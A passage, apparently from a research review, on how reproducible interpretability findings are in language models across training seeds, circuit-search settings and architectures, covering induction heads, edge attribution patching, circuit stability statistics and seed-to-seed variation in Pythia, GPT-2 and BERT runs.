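This does not independently confirm Trott's result, because both studies used the same nine 14M runs. The adjective also always comes immediately before the noun in these sentences, so a previous-token head would attend to it whatever the words meant. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main 14M release by inserting words such as "sort of" between the adjective and the noun. One of their two candidate heads still attended to the adjective, but the other switched to the word just before the noun. They did not repeat this check on the other seeds,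 so many of the heads they found there may be ordinary previous-token heads.

The evidence about function also comes from the main releases. In the main 14M network, disabling the attention of the candidate heads reduced performance relative to the intact network by 21 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. In the main 410M network, which has 16 times as many heads, the effect was about 30 times smaller. The seed comparison shows that similar attention patterns appear in similar places, but not that the heads have the same effect on the model in every run.

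Timing and position are measured on different scales, steps and layers, but one way to compare how well they recur is by how much each finding narrows the search. Training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 17 doublings, and the onset falls within a range of two doublings. The layer falls within a range of two out of six. By this rough standard, timing is more predictable than position in the 14M model, but position is still far from random. If the layer for each seed were chosen at random from the six, all nine would land in the same two layers less than one time in a thousand.

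A researcher looking for either kind of head in a new 14M run should search both layers, because testing only one layer could miss the head, as with the bracket-matching networks.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-supported example of a mechanism that recurs across language models. It lets a model continue a sequence that it has already seen. Suppose a story introduces "Marta Quill" and later mentions "Marta" again. The network predicts "Quill" in two steps:

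1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "Quill" to "Marta" and writes into the residual stream at "Quill" that the preceding token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that followed "Marta". It finds "Quill", attends to it, and raises the score for "Quill" as the next token.

The second step depends on the first, so a transformer normally needs at least two layers to do this. It also means that an induction circuit could change location if either head moved to a different layer.

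Researchers find induction heads by giving a network a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They then measure how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. They use random tokens because the network can't predict them from language patterns learned in training.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form early in training in models of all sizes with at least two layers, after about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Later work found a wider range, from 64 million to 2 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that much of this difference depends on two choices in the training recipe. If B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of training updates before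 induction heads start to form is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With B = 512, it gives about 780 updates, but each update uses 32 times as many tokens, so the total rises to 407 million. Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

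Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Both numbers are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which range from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. A better test would compare the predicted and observed numbers of updates on recipes that weren't used to fit the formula.

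They trained models with six combinations of batch size and sequence length, using three seeds for each, and the onset varied little between seeds. This evidence about seeds is direct, but the sample is small. Together with the formula, it suggests that the training recipe has much more influence on when induction heads form than the seed or model size does. It may also explain the similar timing in Trott's study, because the Pythia models share a training recipe. Agreement across Pythia sizes therefore doesn't show that models trained with different batch sizes would develop previous-token heads at the same point.

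*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests more directly than timing can whether induction heads do the same job in every run. For each of five seeds, it measures how well the network performs when only one of the eight second-layer heads remains. Heads with stronger induction patterns did better on their own in every seed. The main findings about the parts of the circuit also held across seeds, as did the finding that heads that learn faster in isolation become stronger induction heads, though that correlation was weaker.

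There is less evidence about where induction heads form. Many of the networks in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments have only two layers, and in those the induction head can form almost only in the second. Deeper networks have more possible positions. The 50 runs of each of Bali and colleagues' 8-layer models would be useful for studying this, but their general prompts are poorly suited to it because an induction head searches for repeated text and has little effect when nothing repeats.

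Even induction heads recur only under suitable training conditions. Aoyama and colleagues found none of them in networks trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens. Networks with the same architecture developed them when trained on longer or more repetitive text.

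## Circuits found by intervention: repeated searches and retrained models

An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to, but not whether the network's answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers intervene on the network, and they now usually use a search algorithm to find which components matter. Repeated searches of one trained network can return different circuits, so the first step is to measure how much the circuits vary when the weights stay fixed.

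### How edge attribution patching works

Edge attribution patching is one of the most common search methods. An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Each attention head has three separate inputs, and counted this way GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. On the naming task, the search works like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is an ordinary one, and the corrupted prompt has different names, so that it no longer points to the same answer.
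2. Run the network on both prompts and record what every edge carries.
3. On the clean prompt, compute the gradient of the score with respect to each edge. The score is the gap between the right and wrong names, and the gradient is how fast it changes as the edge's value changes.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean values. This estimates how much the score would change if the edge carried the corrupted value.
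5. Average the estimates over all the pairs and keep the edges with the largest averages.

The exact way to measure an edge's effect is to swap its value, rerun the network and measure the change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, estimate that this takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching instead estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

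The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient only describes small changes. Suppose an edge carries 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the score depends on it through ReLU(x − 3). At 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but swapping in the 5 changes the score by 2. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

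### Searching the same weights again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with edge attribution patching it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts makes the error ten times smaller. But when many edges have nearly equal averages, even a small shift can change which of them the last step of the search keeps.

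To see how much this matters, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the prompts with replacement, and repeated the EAP-IG search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16, for example, have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The table gives the average index, followed in brackets by the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network gave different answers.

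| Model | Naming task | Subject-verb agreement | Choosing a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.42 (21%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks. The same search method found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in that model with only one edge, so the results had little room to differ.

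Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. The errors in brackets make this hard to judge, because on two of the three tasks the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full network on at least 66% of prompts. Those circuits don't explain the behaviour, so it's not surprising that they vary. Llama differs from GPT-2 in design and training as well as size. The 0.67 for GPT-2 small on the naming task is more useful because those circuits mostly worked.

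Even that figure is uncertain. When Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts, the overlap for GPT-2 small rose to 0.88, although new prompts should change the circuit at least as much as resampled ones. The error also fell from 11% to 3%, so the two tests probably differed in more than how the prompts were produced.

Some search settings affected the circuit much more than others. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, three combinations of settings for averaging the scores and replacing removed edges gave the same 20-edge circuit. Interpolating between activations instead of inputs gave a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the 20-edge circuit but had almost the same error. On the later-year task, 330 searches with varied settings and data together selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

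Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. GPT-2 small's naming circuit, one of the best-studied in the field, would miss this minimum with an overlap of 0.67 but meet it with 0.88.

### When analysts choose different settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines a practical version of the same question, whether two competent auditors who searched the same network with the same software would file compatible statements about how it works. This matters because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

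Mahale varied seven choices in the circuit search, such as how to score edges, what to replace them with, how to evaluate the circuit and which prompts to sample, using options an auditor could defend. All the searches used GPT-2 small and the naming task. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of circuits), and the second most common placed it in the late layers (28%).

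These headline figures exaggerate the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts imply that about 79% of the pairs compare circuits of different sizes. A 10-edge circuit can't have an overlap above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all 10 edges.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, against 42.30% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore find some real structure, but two auditors would still disagree more than a quarter of the time. Among the smallest circuits, with 10 edges, the statements differed in 45% of pairs for found circuits and 73% for random ones. The averages are lower because every circuit of 5,000 edges or more, found or random, led to the same statement.

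The seeds in this study only determine which prompts are sampled. Fixing the seed lowered the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. A researcher who repeats a search with many prompt seeds and always gets the same circuit has therefore tested the least important of Mahale's seven choices. The study covers one model and one task, so it is unknown how far this applies elsewhere. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

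### Different edges, same mechanism

Circuits with low overlap can still implement the same mechanism. Two months before Mahale's study, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The network sees five random words, a sixth word, ten others, and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. Induction heads perform this kind of task.

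The study varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three sets of prompts for each. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models. The search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

Circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.80 within the smallest model but only 0.39 within the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.01 to 0.03 less. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new prompts, not from the type of word.

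The edges that seemed specific to one band were useful for all of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's specific edges to the core that every band shared, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not break the computation either.

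To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these networks, direct interventions had already shown that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference each time.

So a search can return different edges because a network has redundant routes and the search picks only some of them. Exhaustive searches of toy networks had already found many valid circuits in the same network, and these results suggest that models with up to 1.4 billion parameters have them too.

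If the circuits in that study were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more than their accuracies alone would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and found a value of 0.015.

This shows that the circuits weren't interchangeable, but it's weaker evidence that they used several mechanisms. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and guessing between two names would give about 50%. Circuits that choose at random will agree only by chance. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at sizes where the circuits were accurate, so those circuits made their mistakes on different prompts. But they were still right most of the time, and they could share a mechanism while differing in what disrupts it.

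The two studies can both be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and got circuits that mostly worked, while Mahale combined many methods and got many circuits that didn't. Before treating two different circuits as two mechanisms, a researcher should check that each one reproduces the behaviour, then test each on the prompts that produced the other.

The test of a circuit also has to match the circuit's description. Many studies list a circuit's components but test them with all their outgoing connections intact, including ones the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

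### Keeping the edges that recur

An obvious remedy for edges that appear in some searches but not others is to repeat the search and keep the edges that appear often enough. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with a guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. They delete each prompt at random with probability p, run the search on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include an edge in the circuit if a statistical test shows that it would appear in more than a share τ of such searches. They leave out any edge that is neither reliably in nor reliably out.

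The result can't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For the naming task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 9. This means, with 99.9% confidence, that the certified part of the circuit would stay the same if any nine of their 100 prompts were replaced. The certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the network's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%.

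A high deletion rate makes the guarantee stronger but leaves few prompts for each search. On average, about five prompts remain at p = 0.95 and about one at p = 0.99, the rate used for the later-year task.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not changes to how edges are scored or how their values are replaced. In Mahale's study, those two choices mattered much more than the choice of prompts. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds, but these are analysis seeds, because they applied their method to networks that were already trained.

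### Thirty networks that compute parity

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the weights. They removed nearly all the variation in the analysis by testing every possible set of components instead of searching for a good one.

The smallest networks that He and colleagues trained read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each network has six hidden units that carry information from one digit to the next. The team trained 30 of these networks with the same architecture and recipe but different training seeds, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

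To find which units carry the answer, they copied the values of some units from a run on one sequence into a run on another. Suppose one copy of the network has read 101, which has an even number of 1s, and a second copy has read 100, which has an odd number. They replace the values of some units in the first copy with those from the second, then give the first copy 010 to read. Without the replacement, the right answer would be "odd", since 101010 has three 1s. If the network answers "even", the replaced units carried the information about the second sequence.

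He and colleagues tried all 64 sets of units on all 512 combinations of sequences. For each network, they recorded the size of the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

This is unusually clean evidence that the training seed has an effect, because the networks all behave perfectly, the measurements are exact, and no search could have stopped at the wrong circuit. A researcher who trained one network would have found the most common number of units 63% of the time. Two networks picked at random from the 30 would need different numbers of units about half the time. But these networks are tiny, and the result concerns only how many units carry the answer. Two networks that both need three units could still use them differently.

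### GPT-2 small and five retrained copies

He and colleagues then used the naming task to compare OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five copies that Stanford's Mistral project had trained on open data, using one recipe and five seeds. All six networks chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

Each test used two prompts that differed only in which name they repeated. In one, John gives a drink to Mary, and in the other, Mary gives it to John. He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The test succeeded if the network switched to the other prompt's answer.

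For each network, they chose the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested every single head and every pair among all 144 heads, to make sure they hadn't missed a smaller circuit by considering only those 14. The table shows how often the best set of each size succeeded, and the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

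| Network | Best head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.90 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 |

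These sets are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' 26-component circuit because He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that can redirect the answer at the last word, while Wang and colleagues wanted all the components that do the task. In GPT-2 small, the heads He and colleagues found are three of the four that, in the original account, stop later heads from choosing the repeated name.

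The retrained copies are more similar than they appear from the head numbers. In each, exactly one pair of heads passes the 90% threshold, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. In Trott's terms, the five circuits correspond closely in position, and they also correspond in function, at least on this test. But the test replaces a head's entire output, so it can't show whether the heads pass information along the same edges.

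GPT-2 small is the exception, with three heads instead of two. All six networks have the same width, number of layers and total number of heads. Their designs differ only in that the retrained copies divide the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, counting from one, which makes attention in the later layers more even unless training compensates. GPT-2 small was also trained on different data and with a different seed. Any of these differences could explain the extra head.

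The best pair succeeds 90.5% to 97.5% of the time in the retrained copies, but only 46.6% of the time in GPT-2 small. That is about 14 standard deviations below the copies' average, so ordinary variation between seeds under the Stanford recipe almost certainly didn't cause the gap. However, OpenAI's recipe may vary more from one seed to the next, and we can't tell how much from a single run. Training several copies with the Stanford recipe but without the extra division would at least isolate the effect of that division.

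### How a threshold changes the count

The same measurements of the five retrained copies can suggest perfect agreement or a clear difference between seeds, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, all five copies need two heads. At 95%, three need two heads and the other two need three. At 98%, all five need three.

Seeds 343 and 777 show how this happens. Their best pairs succeed 90.5% and 95.6% of the time, so at a 95% threshold seed 343 needs three heads and seed 777 needs two. This looks like a difference in kind, but the success rates differ by only about five percentage points. The gap between GPT-2 small and the copies doesn't depend on the threshold in this way, because a best pair that succeeds 46.6% of the time would fail at any reasonable threshold.

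Scores close to the 90% threshold also depend on which prompts are sampled. With 2,048 prompt pairs, a success rate of 90.5% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. On another sample, the best two heads for seed 343 could easily score below 90%, and so could the best three heads in GPT-2 small. The networks would then seem to need three and four heads, respectively.

He and colleagues worked out how many interventions a researcher needs to establish such a claim with at most a 5% chance of error. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so a test at half the distance needs about four times as many interventions. For the claim that two heads are enough at 90%, their method typically needed 391 interventions with seed 81, where the best pair scores 97.5%, and 72,728 with seed 343.

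Researchers more often test every candidate on one batch of prompts and see whether any passes. This makes false positives likely because a candidate can pass by chance, just as the best match among many unrelated neurons can look good by chance. In He and colleagues' simulations, the best set's true value was half a percentage point below the threshold. This method still wrongly identified a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

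A simple improvement is to report the best success rate for each number of heads, as in the table above, and compare those rates between runs. A count omits most of the information needed to tell a near miss from a real difference.

### Circuits across training and model size

Before this comparison of retrained copies, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known evidence that language-model circuits are consistent. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study tracked the naming circuit and others through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The individual components changed over time, but the algorithm stayed the same.

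That is good evidence that a description of the algorithm can stay correct even when the heads that implement it change. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the seed, because checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and training history. Models of different sizes don't share these, but they also differ in architecture, so a difference between them could come from either the seed or the architecture.

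The number of heads in a circuit can change within a single run. For seed 21, He and colleagues measured the best pair of heads at five points in the second half of training, when accuracy on the task was already at least 98.5%. The best pair at each point succeeded 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two. The scores vary by 2.6 percentage points, compared with seven between the five finished copies. The seed therefore seems to matter more than exactly when training stops, although only one run was followed in this way.

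The same caution applies to comparisons between published models. He and colleagues studied three Qwen2.5 models that recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three. These counts are reliable for the three sets of weights studied. But there is only one training run at each size, and in the parity networks, changing only the seed often changed the count by one. Until someone retrains at least one of the Qwen models, there is no reason to attribute the difference to model size.

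## Behaviour and learning over repeated training, and the separate effects of initial weights and data order

He and colleagues compared circuits on tasks that every network solved almost perfectly, so the differences they found had to be internal. Small language models make many errors on most tasks, and retrained copies differ in which questions they answer correctly. A circuit that explains how one run answers a question may be missing from another run simply because that run can't answer the question.

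### Ten runs at each of five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to measure how much language models vary between runs. They added nine new seeds to the original run at each size, for a total of 50 runs. A new seed changes the initial weights and the data order together. It also changes the content of the training sequences, because the software shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens.

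Within each model size, the runs reached similar average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, except for two runs that failed at 410 million parameters. They also learned at similar times. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read parts of speech, names and topics from the networks' activations. The classifiers began to improve at about step 1,000, around the time Trott found that previous-token heads form, and came close to their final scores by about step 10,000.

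The curves of these scores over training correlated at 0.99 on average between models of different sizes. This suggests that small models can help predict the timing of changes in larger ones. But as with the timing of attention heads, some of the agreement may come from the shared training recipe, since how fast the representations changed roughly followed the learning rate.

Average scores can be just as stable in larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, differed by up to 1.6 points. The paper's main experiment trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. This extra stage raised the benchmark average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on BLiMP ranged from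 −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with a single seed could have found that it either helped or hurt grammar.

### Equal scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's individual answers with those of the original Pythia of the same size. They used Cohen's kappa, the same measure that Mahale applied to circuits:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

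Suppose two copies answer 200 questions with four options each, and both spread their answers evenly over the options. By chance they would agree on 50 questions. If they agree on 125, kappa is (125 − 50)/(200 − 50), or 0.5. The copies could still have exactly the same accuracy:

| | Copy B right | Copy B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A right | 95 | 25 |
| Copy A wrong | 25 | 55 (30 with the same wrong answer) |

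Each copy gets 120 of the 200 questions right, but on 50 questions one copy is right and the other is wrong. Researchers who study a circuit often keep only the questions their network answers correctly. If they did that with copy A, copy B would get about a fifth of the kept questions wrong.

In the Pythia runs, agreement between runs (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early peak comes from all the networks giving the same wrong default answer. Later in training, each run's answers stabilised, but agreement between runs did not increase.

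The models are small, and on the harder benchmarks every size did no better than chance. When two options are almost tied, a tiny difference between runs is enough to change the answer. A kappa of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the networks strongly favour different answers on a large share of the questions.

Small gaps in average accuracy can also come from luck with the test questions. Two networks that would do equally well on unlimited questions will usually get different scores on a few hundred. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between runs. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT (trained the finished networks further) 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only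 0.21, so they accounted for about 7% of the variance. For the larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so real differences accounted for about 86%.

The smaller BERT's runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of questions scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on another set, so choosing the best-scoring seed to study would have gained almost nothing.

### Two runs that went wrong

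Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia had sudden jumps in training loss, and their accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs. No other run qualified. With ten runs, this rule can miss failures because two equally bad runs would raise the standard deviation enough that neither would count as an outlier.

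They also looked for signs of failure in the weights. For each checkpoint they calculated statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. The successful runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two failed runs entered one state too early and never moved to the usual next one. This difference appeared long before their accuracy fell.

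The time each run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy at 410 million parameters. But the five counts leave four free predictors for ten runs, which would explain about 44% of the variation by chance, and much of the variation came from the two failed runs. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, the same method explained only 3%. The method can be used to identify a failed run but hasn't been shown to rank healthy ones. It is also of little use so far as an early warning, since reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

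Anyone who uses only a few of these runs should check which ones they have. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used three runs at 410 million parameters, including the failed seed 3, and reports that this run behaved differently from the others.

### Runs that divide into kinds

Networks can also differ sharply without any sign of failure in training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known early example. It fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.90 if the three possible answers are equally common.

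McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the original. A network using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The networks' accuracy on examples like this, where subject and object change places, ranged from 0% to 66%. They were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence, so the variation was concentrated in cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

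Juneja and colleagues later found that the networks also formed two groups in weight space. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the networks by whether a low-error path connected their weights produced essentially the same groups as sorting them by accuracy on the shortcut sentences. Reordered hidden units probably don't explain this division, because all 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights.

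Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar divisions in networks trained from scratch. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low, with few copies in between.

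Differences between seeds can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 40% of runs at one model size succeed, with about 90% accuracy, and the rest score zero. The average is 36%, though no run scores close to that. If 60% of runs succeed at the next size, the average rises only to 54%, but the median run goes from 0% to about 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each size might conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the larger size, even though the chance that a run learns it has risen by only 20 percentage points.

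A falling average can also mislead. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to count, average accuracy fell over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Another experiment trained 80 networks at each setting to turn statements into questions. The statement "the dog that can't swim can run" should become "can the dog that can't swim run?", which moves the main verb's "can". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and gives "can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules fit all the question examples in the training data. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the rules differ. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The six-layer networks applied a rule more consistently, but it was harder to predict which one.

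Zhao and colleagues checked that these clusters weren't produced by the way they scored answers. A network that gets every digit right except one fails an exact-match test, so accuracy can exaggerate small differences. The clusters remained when they measured the loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly. For two of the experiments they also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with one peak, and it rejected a single peak. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had only one peak across 80 seeds, so the clusters could not be detected from it.

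Their evidence from a full-size language model is more limited. They gave the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights 80 times, then trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With 10% MMLU data, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. They also shared almost all their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how often retraining the whole model from scratch would produce similar differences in ability.

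For studying circuits, distinct clusters of training runs are more informative than a general spread of scores, because runs in different clusters may use different mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues cite work that links such clusters to different internal mechanisms.

### Six seeds of three architectures

Most of these studies change only the seed. Comparing its influence with that of the architecture requires several seeds of several architectures, all trained on the same data. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained such a set of models for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. It includes six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, all with 130 to 169 million parameters. Mamba and RWKV process text without standard attention.

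Each seed set the initial weights and the data order. The same six seeds served all three architectures, so the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV networks with a given seed saw the same text at every step. The 18 networks form 153 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seed | 45 | Architecture |
| Different architecture, same seed | 18 | Data order |
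| Different architecture and seed | 90 | Neither |

Comparing the average agreement within these groups would show how much each factor matters. It would also isolate the effect of data order, because a shared seed can't give a transformer and a Mamba network meaningfully matching initial weights. If same-seed pairs of different architectures agreed more than the 90 pairs that share neither seed nor architecture, the shared data order would have to be the reason.

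Michaelov and colleagues measured the probability each network gave to particular words in about 78,000 sentences. From step 80 onwards, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures. The networks also went through the same phases, first predicting words mainly by how common they are, then increasingly by the few words before them.

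So neither the seed nor the architecture changed these predictions much, but a single lower limit for all the pairs doesn't show which mattered more. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, so one factor could still matter several times as much as the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues' comparison of sparse features gave separate figures, and there a new architecture lowered the match only slightly more than a new seed did.

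The high correlation comes partly from the task. Any network that has learned which words are common will give "the" a higher probability than "marzipan", and this alone makes predictions correlate. At one point in training, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variance in some networks' predictions. Training of the 18 networks also stopped after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used for the released Pythia models, so the networks may differ more in abilities that develop later.

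### What a chosen start can do

Initial weights can make up for much of the difference between architectures if researchers choose them deliberately. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning, optimising the initial weights and learning rates of 430 networks so that each could learn a new task from a few examples. They compared four architectures, including transformers and the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

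In one task, the networks saw ten labelled pictures of simple objects and had to learn the rule behind the labels, such as "red and square". Average accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 84.2% across architectures with random starting weights, and from 93.5% to 94.6% with starting weights optimised by meta-learning, so the gap narrowed from 6.7 points to 1.1. Scores near 100% leave less room for a gap, which somewhat exaggerates the narrowing. On modular arithmetic, the architectures still differed considerably after meta-learning, and every architecture did badly on problems far from those it was trained on.

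These initial weights contain knowledge from thousands of earlier tasks, while an ordinary seed draws each weight at random. Bencomo and colleagues therefore show how much initial weights could matter, though the difference between two random starts usually matters far less. Their result is a reason not to treat the architecture as the only built-in influence on what a network learns.

### Crossing every start with every data order

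To separate the two halves of a training seed, a researcher can train a network with every combination of several initialisations and several data orders. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Changing one half while holding the other fixed is cheaper but can mislead, as these made-up accuracies show:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights 1 | 90 | 70 |
| Initial weights 2 | 70 | 90 |

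Average accuracy is 80 for both sets of initial weights and for both data orders, so all the variation comes from how the weights and order combine. Someone who varies only one of them may wrongly conclude that it causes the variation, because changing either the initial weights or data order 1 while keeping the other fixed lowers accuracy by 20 points.

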